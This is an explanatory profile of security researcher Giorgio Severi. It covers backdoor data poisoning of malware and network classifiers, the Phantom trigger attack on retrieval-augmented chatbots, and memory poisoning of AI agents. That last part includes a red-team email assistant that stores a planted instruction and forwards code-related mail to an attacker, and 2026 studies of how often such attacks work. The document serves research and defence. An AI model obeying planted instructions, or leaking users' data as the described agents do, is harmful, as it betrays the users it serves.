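# Giorgio Severi: from doctoral research on data poisoning to Microsoft's AI Red Team

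## Who is Giorgio Severi, and what is data poisoning?

Giorgio Severi is a computer security researcher who studies how attackers can corrupt machine-learning systems, especially by tampering with their training data. He received his doctorate from Northeastern University in Boston in 2024 and now works for Microsoft. His author page on the company's security blog, *Giorgio Severi posts*, lists him as a Senior AI Safety Researcher on the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own AI systems to find their weaknesses before outsiders do. According to the page, his job is "to assess the security and safety of large, multimodal, and agentic AI systems", and he concentrates on poisoning and long-term memory. Multimodal systems handle images and sound as well as text, and agentic systems take actions for a user.

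Poisoning runs through most of what he has published, and the career is hard to follow without it.

### How poisoning works

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. An email provider's spam filter, for example, is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It learns from many old messages labeled "spam" or "legitimate", often by users clicking a button. Anyone who can add messages or labels to this training data can influence what the filter learns. A spammer could poison the filter by opening a thousand accounts and marking junk as legitimate. If this works, the filter gets worse for everybody, and the provider soon notices.

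A more patient spammer wants the filter to keep working, except that it learns to treat any message containing the words "greetings from Lake Orta" as legitimate. This exception is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The provider tests the filter on ordinary mail, none of which contains the trigger phrase, and finds nothing wrong. Months later the spammer adds the phrase to advertisements for fake pills, and the filter lets them into the inbox.

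The spammer can do this with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker supplies training examples but cannot change their labels. The spammer sends out thousands of harmless newsletters, all with greetings from Lake Orta, and the recipients correctly leave them in the inbox. An auditor looking for mislabelled messages finds none, but the filter still learns to associate the phrase with legitimate mail.

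Severi's doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024), defines a trigger as a combination of features and chosen values that the model comes to associate with a target category, so a trigger need not be a phrase. A feature is one measured property of an input, such as a file's size. Severi credits Gu and colleagues with introducing backdoors to modern machine learning. They used small patterns of pixels, including a yellow square resembling a Post-it note, to fool classifiers of handwritten digits and street signs. Their attack also changed the labels of the doctored images. Other researchers later developed clean-label versions for images, and Severi's doctoral work applied the clean-label approach to malware detectors.

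All of this happens before the model goes into service. In slides for a 2021 conference talk, Pearce and Severi (2021), in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, put poisoning alone on that side of the line and four other kinds of attack on the far side:

| Attack | When | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Before deployment | A corrupted model in service |
| Evasion | After deployment | A misclassified input |
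| Extraction | After deployment | A local copy of the model |
| Inversion | After deployment | A reconstruction of what the training data looked like |
| Inference | After deployment | Confirmation that a particular record was in the training data |

Evasion and backdoors can both get spam into the inbox. In evasion, the filter is unchanged and the spammer has to find a disguise that gets past it, such as writing "v1agra" for "viagra". A spammer who uses a backdoor alters the filter in advance and can then paste the same trigger into any message to get it through.

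Poisoning requires access to the training data, so in their slides Pearce and Severi recommend it only "if you understand the model and have access", while they recommend extraction "all the time". How much poisoning matters in practice therefore depends on how often attackers have that access. Severi argues in his thesis that attackers increasingly have it, because developers now train on data from sources they do not control.

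### Career

According to his CV, Severi earned a bachelor's degree (2011 to 2014) and a master's degree (2015 to 2018) from Sapienza University of Rome. His bachelor's thesis was on location-based advertising for Android phones. His master's thesis, *Malwords*, classified malicious programs by the text found in a computer's memory.

He spent the summer of 2017 at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, working on the same subject. The result was *Malrec* (2018), with Severi as first author alongside Tim Leek and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt. Analysts commonly study malware by running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment that logs what the program does. Ordinary sandboxes log only a little so that they run fast, and an analyst cannot later recover what wasn't logged. Malrec records the whole machine's execution, so an analyst can replay it exactly and take new measurements later. According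 to the abstract on his publications page, the team released 66,301 malware recordings, collected over two years, and tried two analyses on them, one of which sorted malware into families by text in memory, as his master's thesis had.

*Malrec* presented a tool and a dataset for defending against malware. But its last author also co-wrote *BadNets*, the paper with the yellow square.

In autumn 2018 Severi began his doctorate at Northeastern under Alina Oprea, a professor who works on machine-learning security. A speaker biography from those years, *Giorgio Severi* on the security conference database InfoconDB, describes him as particularly interested in ways to subvert the training of machine-learning models. His first work of this kind came out of a summer 2019 internship at the security company FireEye in Reston, Virginia, where, according to his CV, he developed backdoor attacks on malware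 classifiers.

That summer Severi also began a long association with Scott Coull of FireEye. Severi, Coull and Jim Meyer presented the early work at a conference on applied machine learning in Washington in 2019. In 2021 they published the full attack with Oprea at USENIX Security, one of the main academic conferences in the field. FireEye's business was catching malware, so Severi developed the attack with people who had a practical interest in whether it would work. Coull, David Krisiloff and Severi are the inventors on an October 2022 US patent for detecting cybersecurity threats with transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task for another. Coull then sat on Severi's thesis committee, with Oprea, Cristina Nita-Rotaru and William Robertson.

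Severi's work with Microsoft also began with internships. In 2021 he worked remotely for the machine-learning red team at Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, and in 2022 he spent a summer in Redmond with the AI Red Team. His CV describes both jobs in the same words, as developing attacks to test large machine-learning systems already in use, but does not name the systems.

Will Pearce led the red team at Azure Trustworthy ML when he and Severi spoke at Black Hat Europe in London in November 2021. Black Hat is a conference for security professionals, and the two aimed the talk at people who break into systems for a living but had not yet attacked a machine learning model. According to the abstract, these people had fewer papers and PhDs than academics, but they had data, domain knowledge and the right mindset. Pearce and Severi concluded in their slides that attacks on machine learning were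 already practical, that many were fairly simple, and that much of ordinary security practice, such as logging and access control, also applies to machine learning.

In 2022 Severi, as first author, published "Bad Citrus" with Pearce and Oprea, on reducing the resources needed for evasion. An attacker who cannot experiment freely on a target model can develop attacks on a stand-in and hope they also fool the target. They found that this works better the closer the stand-in is to the target, and proposed using LIME, a technique for explaining a model's predictions, to estimate that distance before choosing a stand-in.

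Severi's thesis is dated 24 July 2024, and he most likely joined Microsoft full time in the second half of that year. His biography from SANS, a company that trains security professionals, puts the doctorate before the job, but neither it nor Microsoft's own page gives a start date. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in January 2025, lists him among its Microsoft authors.

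### Other papers from the doctoral years

Severi also co-wrote several papers outside his work on security software. He is first author, which usually means he led the work, on only the second of the four below.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), led by Matthew Jagielski, showed how to make a model fail on one naturally occurring group of inputs without a trigger. In the spam example, the filter might block all mail from small charities. The team proved that under some assumptions no defence against this is possible.

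*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022) concerns models that many devices train together, each keeping its own data and sending only updates to a central server. Severi and five colleagues showed that an attacker can ruin a model's accuracy on one category of data just by blocking traffic from carefully chosen devices. In the thesis version, which used the text dataset DBPedia, an attacker who knew which 15 devices held the relevant data could cut accuracy on that category to 6% by blocking five of them, and to zero by blocking ten. A real attacker would have to approximate that knowledge by watching the network. The team also built a defence in which the server identifies devices whose updates improve accuracy on the targeted category and samples them more often.

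The two 2023 papers are about privacy. *Chameleon*, led by Harsh Chaudhari, deals with an attacker who wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and who sees only the model's final answer, not a confidence score. Earlier attacks of this kind failed when false alarms had to be rare, and Chaudhari's team did much better by poisoning the training data first. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, led by Edoardo Debenedetti with Severi as second author, showed that components around a model can leak information that the model itself does not. One example is a filter that stops a language model from repeating its training data. By exploiting the filter, an attacker could reconstruct private keys from the training set exactly, even when the model had not memorised them.

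### Phantom and the move to language models

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, May 2024) connects this period more directly to his present job. Chaudhari and Severi are joint first authors, listed alphabetically. The paper describes an attack on chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation. Before answering, such a chatbot searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and gives the best matches to its language model. The attacker adds one document to the collection, which is meant to be retrieved only when a user's question contains a chosen trigger, such as the name "LeBron James".

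Getting that conditional behaviour is the hard part. Simply repeating the trigger many times in the document did not work, as the search never ranked the passage among its top results. The team instead searched for a string of text that minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{sim}(p, q_i) - \mathrm{sim}(p, q_i \oplus t)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the planted passage, $q_i$ an ordinary question, $q_i \oplus t$ the same question with the trigger added, and sim the score the system uses to rank passages. When $L$ is low, the system scores the passage as irrelevant to ordinary questions but relevant to the same questions with the trigger added. The attackers start with a blank string and replace its tokens (words or pieces of words) one position at a time, each time choosing the replacement they expect to lower $L$ most. They separately optimise a second string that gets the language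 model to obey a command in the passage: refuse to answer, disparage the person named, insult the user, or reveal the retrieved documents.

The attack worked on several open models and carried over to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It also worked on Nvidia's Chat with RTX, even though the team didn't know how Nvidia had built it.

Strictly speaking, this is not data poisoning as defined above, because the attacker doesn't change the model's training. Chaudhari and colleagues say they mimic a backdoor's effect by planting text that the model will read later. Severi's case study at Microsoft, on poisoning an AI agent's memory, involves much the same weakness.

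### What he has said in public

Severi's public record consists of research papers, the thesis, the patent, conference talks and, since he joined Microsoft, posts on its security blog. Almost all of it concerns attacks on machine learning and defences against them. One exception is a 2023 paper, led by Sara Di Bartolomeo, that tested whether ChatGPT could lay out graphs.

At Microsoft, Severi's work has shifted to language models and agents. Besides working on the memory study and a scanner for backdoored models, he was second author, after Daniel Jones, of *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025). It analyzes the security of agents that operate a computer through its screen, based on tests of products already in use. He also co-wrote *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post of 12 November 2026 about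 how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Its five named authors are listed alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show who led the work.

Web and news searches for his name turn up technical texts, but no statement on extinction risk or AI regulation. That is weak evidence that he has never made one, and no evidence of what he thinks. Some of his work does touch on social questions. The abstract for the Black Hat talk lists people wrongly identified as criminals and home buyers wrongly refused mortgages among the harms that unsecured AI was already causing in 2021. In a footnote to the thesis, Severi acknowledges that people might attack machine-learning systems for activism, for political disobedience or to protect users' privacy, but he treats the question as outside the scope of the work.

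## How did his doctoral work attack and defend security software?

Severi spent most of his thesis building attacks, and he argued that good defences have to start from an accurate idea of what attackers can do. He pointed to software and hardware security, where published attacks shaped the protections computers now have. He wanted published attacks to shape protections for the training of machine-learning models too.

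He also thought that security models were more exposed to poisoning than most, because criminals have an obvious reason to corrupt them and the training data is expensive to check. Companies can pay people online to confirm that a picture of a cat shows a cat, but deciding whether a program file is harmless takes an expert analyst, and a security vendor may need tens or hundreds of millions of files to train a model.

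### The attack on malware classifiers

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2021, starts from the way vendors get their training files. Many come from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. The platform scans each upload with a set of antivirus engines, and their verdicts become the labels. The attacker can't control these labels, so the attack has to work without changing them, which makes it a clean-label attack.

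In much of the earlier research on backdoors, the attacker trains all or part of the model and gives it to the victim. Severi and colleagues thought security companies were too cautious to accept such a model, so they assumed an attacker who only supplies data.

The attack works like the Lake Orta newsletters, but with a pattern of feature values instead of the phrase. The attacker uploads harmless files that have the pattern, and the antivirus engines correctly label them benign. The vendor's model later lets through malware with the same pattern.

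The hard part is choosing the pattern, because the attacker wants to use a handful of features out of thousands. The team chose them with SHAP values. A SHAP value is a number that says how much one feature pushed a model's prediction towards or away from a category. The method approximates the model's decision on a single file with a sum:

$$g(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the file's $j$th feature, $\phi_j$ is that feature's contribution, and $\phi_0$ is a baseline. Positive contributions push the model towards "malware" and negative ones towards "benign". For one harmless file in the thesis, the version number of a tool used to build the program pushed strongly towards "benign", and the number of executable sections pushed towards "malware". The contributions summed to −0.15, which corresponds to a 46% probability of malware.

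Adding up a feature's SHAP values over many files shows how much the feature matters to the model overall. Researchers developed methods like SHAP to help people understand a model's decisions, but they are also useful to attackers because SHAP requires only the model's answers, not access to its inner workings.

### Strength against stealth

The team tried two ways of building the pattern. One chooses features and values separately, first taking the features with the most influence on the model, then giving each a value that is either rare or a weak indicator of whether a file is safe. The model has little evidence about such values, so a few poisoned files can determine how it treats them. But the result may resemble no real program, because values that each appear in real files may not appear together. Once the pattern included three or four features, no real file in the data matched all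 of it, which makes the poisoned files easier to find.

The combined strategy imitates normal files. It picks the feature and value that point most strongly to a benign file, discards every file without that value, and makes its next choice from those that remain, so the finished pattern always exists in real harmless software. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files matched it. The attacker loses some influence over what the model learns, because many ordinary files share the pattern with the poisoned ones.

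### The 1% case

The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset with 2,351 features for each of 1.1 million Windows programs. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. The team attacked the decision-tree model that came with the dataset, LightGBM, and their own neural network, EmberNN. Before any poisoning, LightGBM wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless files and missed 1.7% of malware. EmberNN did slightly better on both.

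In one experiment on LightGBM, the team poisoned 6,000 of the 600,000 files, or 1%, with a pattern of eight features. They then added the pattern to malware that the clean model had caught, so the baseline accuracy on this malware was 100% by definition. Accuracy fell to 2.8% when the features and values were chosen separately, and to 23.7% with the combined strategy. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6%, and the false alarm rate rose only from 1.12% to 1.16% or 1.17%, so a vendor testing the model on ordinary files would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

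The table gives the share of triggered malware that each model still caught after 1% poisoning:

| Model | Features in the pattern | Separate choice, rare values | Separate choice, uninformative values | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 4 | 30.9% | 40.3% | 54.3% |
| LightGBM | 8 | 14.9% | 2.8% | 23.7% |
| LightGBM | 16 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| EmberNN | 16 | 33.5% | 36.8% | 11.1% |
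| EmberNN | 32 | 12.1% | 20.4% | 5.1% |
| EmberNN | 128 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Against LightGBM, the stealthier combined strategy was somewhat weaker than separate choice when the pattern was small, but almost as strong at 16 features. Against EmberNN, the combined strategy was consistently stronger. With separate choice, an unpoisoned EmberNN also often mistook harmless files containing the pattern for malware, which is a problem for an attacker who needs those files to look harmless.

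The attacker didn't need full access to the target model or the training data either. A 16-feature pattern designed on one model, EmberNN, cut the accuracy of another, LightGBM, on triggered malware by about 82%. An attacker with a fifth of the training data did nearly as well as one with all of it.

All of these attackers could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In real programs, however, changing one property can alter others or stop the program from working. The team found 17 features they could reliably change in real Windows files and repeated the attack with only those.

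The attack became much weaker in this setting. In the runs used to test defences, again with 6,000 poisoned files, LightGBM still caught 56% of triggered malware under the best separate choice and 83% under the combined strategy. EmberNN caught 41% and 85%. Severi and colleagues describe the attack's effectiveness as "slightly decreased", which seems to understate the drop, since 16 unrestricted features had let nearly all the malware past LightGBM. Even so, missing 44% of an attacker's malware is a serious failure for a security product.

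The team also ran altered programs to see whether they still worked. The harmless ones stayed harmless. Of 100 malicious programs, 93 had shown malicious behaviour before the changes, but only 47 still did with the LightGBM pattern and 44 with the EmberNN pattern. In many other cases the team could not apply the pattern, mostly because the file was already too large. An attacker could tolerate these failures because they would need only a few thousand poisoned files, and they could also write new programs to fit the pattern.

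Tests on other file types gave similar results with 30-feature patterns. On a set of 10,000 PDFs, poisoning 1.5% of the training data cut a classifier's accuracy on triggered malware to 21% on average, though results varied widely at lower rates. On Android apps, poisoning 2% of the data cut it to 43%. In every case the attacker had to know which features the model used, and the team lists this as a limitation. They ran every test on public research datasets and did not try to poison a vendor's product.

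Later papers examine parts of the attack that the 2021 paper covered more briefly. *RAMP* (2026) focuses on which files to poison, and cites findings that the attack is stronger when the poisoned files are hard for the model to learn, or are harmless files that resemble malware. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how the choice of values, on its own, affects the attack's strength and detectability.

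### From files to network traffic

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, applied the attack to models that watch a network for malicious traffic. These models work from totals and counts over all the connections a computer makes in, say, 30 seconds, and an attacker can only add connections, not remove them. The team worked out an ideal pattern, then looked for real connections that came close to producing it. To make these less conspicuous, they filled in the remaining details with values typical of normal traffic, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the fields in a traffic log depend on one another. Against a decision-tree classifier looking for a botnet (a group of hijacked computers), poisoning 0.1% of the training data let through up to 70% of the traffic carrying the pattern, and poisoning 1% let through 95%. A standard anomaly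 detector could barely tell poisoned data from clean. But when the classifier learned its own features from the traffic, the attack succeeded less than 7% of the time at 1% poisoning. Severi notes in the thesis that the patterns made with the Bayesian network could also fool an unpoisoned neural network, so some of their success against neural networks was evasion rather than poisoning.

### Why the first defences fell short

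The 2021 paper tested three defences against the 17-feature attacks. Isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, worked best. It found all 6,000 poisoned files when the attacker had chosen features and values separately, but it also threw out 11,000 to 15,000 harmless ones. Against the combined strategy, it found 204 of the 6,000 in the LightGBM test and 175 in the EmberNN test.

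The other two, a clustering method and a statistical test for hidden subgroups, never found all the poisoned files, and they discarded between 45,000 and 138,000 of the 300,000 harmless ones. The team adapted both from image-recognition defenses that examine a neural network's internal representation of the data, but had to apply them to the raw features, where the poisoned files stood out much less.

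Isolation forest would thus have stopped the stronger attack but not the combined one, which at this poisoning rate got only about one in six triggered files past either model.

Many other defences need a set of training examples known to be clean. In 2021 Severi and his co-authors assumed that security companies would have such a set. By 2024 he had dropped that assumption because expert checking is expensive. He tested one such defence, Selective Amnesia, which makes a neural network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on clean data. With a clean set 5% the size of the training data, the defence reduced an attack's success on network traffic from about 65% to 30%. A 1% set was too small to stop the attack.

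### The thesis's own defence

Severi's alternative needs no clean dataset and works with any type of classifier. It exploits two limits on the attacker, who has to use influential features and can hide poisoned examples only among those labelled benign. The defense also appeared as a separate paper, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024).

1. The defender keeps only the most influential features, 4 for network traffic and 16 for program files.
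2. An algorithm sorts the examples labelled benign into clusters. Poisoned examples share a pattern, so they tend to end up together in a few small clusters.
3. The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it together with the malicious examples. The next step is to measure the model's loss, meaning how wrong its predictions are, on each of the other clusters. The 5% of clusters with the lowest loss join the training set, the defender retrains the model, and the process repeats until 80% of the clusters are in. Poisoned clusters tend to have high loss and so to be left over.
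4. The defender either deletes the leftover clusters (filtering) or keeps them and overwrites their most influential features with values from the accepted data (patching).

On botnet traffic with a decision-tree classifier, attacks had succeeded 51% to 88% of the time. Filtering cut this to between 0% and 6%, but it could also lower the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious traffic a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. After filtering, the F1 score was between 86% and 97%, depending on the poisoning rate, compared with 96% for a model trained without poison or filtering. With patching, the F1 score stayed between 91% and 95%, but up to 11% of attacks succeeded.

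Neural networks fared much worse, with F1 scores of 46% to 65% after filtering, against 93% for a clean network. Severi includes these figures in a table, but his discussion of the lost performance gives only the range for decision trees. The claim that the method keeps models useful is therefore well supported for decision trees but not for neural networks.

For malware, he attacked a LightGBM model trained on a random tenth of the EMBER training data. With separately chosen features, filtering cut the attack's success rate from 34% to 7% at 1% poisoning, and from 99% to 6% at 4% poisoning. Patching did not help. At 2% poisoning, the attack succeeded more often after patching (68%) than with no defence (59%). These are averages of two runs, so small differences mean little. After filtering, the model wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless files. The clean 2021 model flagged 1.1%, but it had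 ten times as much training data, so the comparison is rough.

Severi also tried a more selective version, which removes only clusters whose loss drops unusually sharply once the model has trained on them. At 4% poisoning, it reduced the success rate of the combined strategy, which had defeated the earlier defences, from 49% to 1.5%. On network traffic, however, the main attack still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time at all but the lowest poisoning rate, so a defender would have to know which version suits the data.

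Severi acknowledges that the method is a heuristic and comes with no guarantees. An attacker who knows about it could mix unimportant features into the pattern so that poisoned examples no longer cluster together. He expects this to weaken the attack, but it would also make the poison harder to find.

### Where he thought research should go

In the last chapter, Severi discusses systems that his experiments did not cover. He calls for more research on poisoning models that learn by trial and error or from unlabelled data, since cheap unlabelled data was becoming more important. He also calls for more research on attacks like *Phantom*, which can do more damage if the language model can operate other software.

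He doubted that any single defence would hold for long and recommended combining several: tracking where data comes from, checking code and ready-made models before using them, making training more robust, and keeping the means to investigate a suspected attack afterwards. For language models, he suggested using a second, well-trained model to flag improbable text in fine-tuning data and document collections. He described agent security as a field "still in its infancy". He proposed detecting abnormal interactions between agents and, more tentatively, proving mathematically that an agent system has certain security properties.

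## What does Microsoft's AI Red Team do, and what did he show about agent memory?

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to find ordinary security flaws in AI products and to test whether attackers could evade classifiers. The team later expanded its work to generative AI, agents, and harms such as illegal or hateful output. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products. It only looks for problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

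Severi is one of 26 authors of *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, so its lessons are the team's views, not just his. The team found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that real attackers prefer them because they are cheap and need no access to a model's inner workings. These simple attacks differ from the optimised ones Severi studied during his doctorate. The team also advises developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. It aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker, since it doesn't expect anyone to make AI systems completely secure.

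### Why a poisoned memory lasts

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The system may follow them because language models don't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the material they are processing. Normally the hidden instructions stop affecting the system when the session ends.

But many assistants now keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can try to get false facts or instructions into those notes, which is called memory poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which Severi co-wrote, gives the example of an email claiming that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant with memory might save the claim as the user's preference and leak every invoice from then on, whereas one without memory might leak just one.

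The attacker has to succeed only once. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so the agents later treat the attacker's text as trusted knowledge. As with *Phantom*, the attack doesn't change the model itself.

### The poisoned email assistant

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025 by Pete Bryan, Severi and colleagues, catalogues the ways AI agents can fail. Microsoft credits Bryan with leading the taxonomy and Severi with leading its case study on memory poisoning. The taxonomy lists memory poisoning as an existing problem that agents make worse, because they depend more on memory and act with more autonomy.

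For the case study, the team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could reply to a message, ignore it or notify the user. The assistant had procedural memory (how to do things), episodic memory (past events) and semantic memory (facts). It had tools for reading and writing these memories and decided when to use them.

The attack was a single email that arrived before all the others. It looked like a colleague's routine question about software documentation, but it also told the assistant to remember to send future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant put this malicious text into its own memory, whereas in *Phantom* the attacker had to get a document into the chatbot's collection.

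The team then sent 30 test emails, ten for each of the three possible responses. The attack was meant to affect the ten that needed a reply, because they were all about internal code. The assistant forwarded four of these to the attacker and replied to the other six without checking its memory.

The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions so that it would search its memory before replying to any email and save new information relevant to the user's work. The assistant now always checked its memory, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. A developer might well add the same instructions to make an assistant more useful.

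These are small numbers from one model and one kind of request, and the team doesn't say how many trials produced the second figure. But the explanation is more convincing than the numbers alone, because the failures in the first test came from skipped memory checks, and the attack became much more reliable once the assistant stopped skipping them.

The attack was also hard to notice. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, much as Severi's poisoned malware classifiers still worked on ordinary files. At first, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which revealed the attack. After the team reworded the malicious instruction, the assistant replied normally and then forwarded the thread separately.

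### Attempts outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers reported that companies were trying something similar for marketing. Some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 such prompts in links that people had received by email. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding these buttons were freely available.

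This shows that people outside research labs have a motive to poison memories and are trying to do it. The researchers counted attempts, so their figures don't measure how often the poisoning succeeds, and they found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The route also differed from Severi's because the user had to click a link.

The AI Red Team revised the taxonomy in June 2026 after a year of testing agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that testers saw memory poisoning at "high frequency", often combined with prompt injection, and that one successful injection was enough to affect later sessions. Microsoft gives no counts.

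The revision also adds a related category, session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces misleading information early in a long session. This information biases the agent's later decisions even though no single step looks suspicious. The attack could work even on an agent with no long-term memory. Microsoft does not name Severi as a contributor to the revision.

### How often the attack works

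Several groups measured memory poisoning in 2026, and the results depend heavily on how an assistant uses its memory. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, which used the same language model. Attackers got their text into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and into Hermes's 67%. Once there, the text affected a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. This fits the jump in Severi's case study, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

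In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by hiding instructions in documents that a user might share with an assistant. GPT-5.5 saved a planted false preference or belief in 99.8% of tries, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64%. For instructions meant to change what the assistant would do with its tools, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%.

They also estimated how often the whole attack would work, from the document to the later behaviour. When the user's later request related to the false memory, the attack succeeded 41% to 74% of the time for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and 3% to 66% for actions. When the request was unrelated, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. Severi's ten target emails were all about the subject of the planted instruction, so his case study tested the attack under conditions that favoured it.

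*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack even closer to his, in which one crafted email can plant a memory that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic.

Coding agents seem harder to poison in this way. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found it difficult to get Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to overwrite their own memory files with outside content, though they only explored this briefly. They then planted malicious text in the files themselves to test what would happen if an attacker found another way to alter them. The results varied widely. With Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code never leaked the user's private key in ten trials, but in nine of ten it installed an outdated software package with known security holes.

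In another test, Opus recognised and ignored a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card, but it usually left the rule in the file and asked the user whether to delete it. A less careful model could still follow the rule in a later session.

### Does a full memory protect the assistant?

Severi's poisoned email arrived first, so it competed with few other entries in the assistant's memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that this kind of test exaggerates the danger. They studied an agent that answers questions about hospital patients and keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the agent return one patient's data when somebody asked about another.

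With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six legitimate entries already in memory, success fell to 7% and 0%. Two of the six were about the targeted patient, and the agent retrieved only the few entries worded most like the question, so genuine entries could displace the false ones. The experiment used one pair of patients and one question, so it is weak evidence about assistants in general, but the objection applies directly to Severi's case study.

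*MemoryDojo*, released in November 2026, tests it on a larger scale. David Yang led the work while at Microsoft, and Severi is listed last, as senior researchers often are. The team put agents through long series of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In one early task, a tool returned a result containing a malicious instruction. The attacker did nothing more, and the team watched what happened in later sessions.

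They compared five open-source memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model. When memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, the instruction affected 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The team then had another model rewrite the instruction by trial and error for each system, which raised the range to 9–46%.

In a harder test, they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed different kinds of task together:

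| Memory system | Malicious instruction stored | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 38% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 19% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 44% | 5.3% | 45% |

Adding the earlier conversations to the same mixed tasks reduced the share of later tasks the attack affected in every system, and on Letta the attack stopped working. Sunil's team was therefore right that legitimate memories weaken the attack. But four of the five systems still stored the malicious instruction almost every time, and an attacker who wants one leaked document needs the attack to work only once. With Memora, the attack affected about one task in 19 but nearly half of all runs, which averaged about 22 tasks each.

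These percentages are not directly comparable with the 80% in the email study. Severi's team counted only emails on the targeted subject, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated to the attacker's aim.

They also found that poison can spread within a memory. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, which creates another malicious entry. Several matching entries can make the instruction look like established practice, and deleting the original no longer removes the problem.

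### Defences

The case study proposes two defences. The assistant should be able to save a memory only if something outside it has authenticated or validated the update, and the system should check that a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues recommend limiting which parts of a system can read or write memory, monitoring memory, and letting users edit its contents. Severi's team did not test any of these defences on the email assistant.

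Requiring approval for every memory would make an assistant that learns by itself somewhat less convenient. It may also offer limited protection if a busy user gives the approval, since the red team's testers regularly got past human approval steps in the year before the June 2026 revision.

Existing filters for prompt injection help only partly. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or relied on repetition, but only 43% of those disguised as ordinary facts or records of past work. A false statement about company policy can look just like a true one, so they recommend checking what an agent is about to store as well as what it reads. Severi's team had proposed something similar a year earlier.

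Telling an assistant not to save memories from outside documents can work very well, but not for every model. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the wording of such a warning. On Kimi K2.6, it cut the rate at which false preferences and beliefs entered memory from 95% to 6%, but an attack tailored to the warning raised it to 65%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed at zero even against the tailored attack.

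## Can a hidden backdoor in a language model be found?

A backdoor in a language model exists only as small changes to the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody can open it and delete it the way a user can often delete a false entry in an assistant's memory. Severi's defence for malware classifiers searched the training data for poisoned examples, but people who download a finished language model rarely get its training data.

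### Sleeper agents

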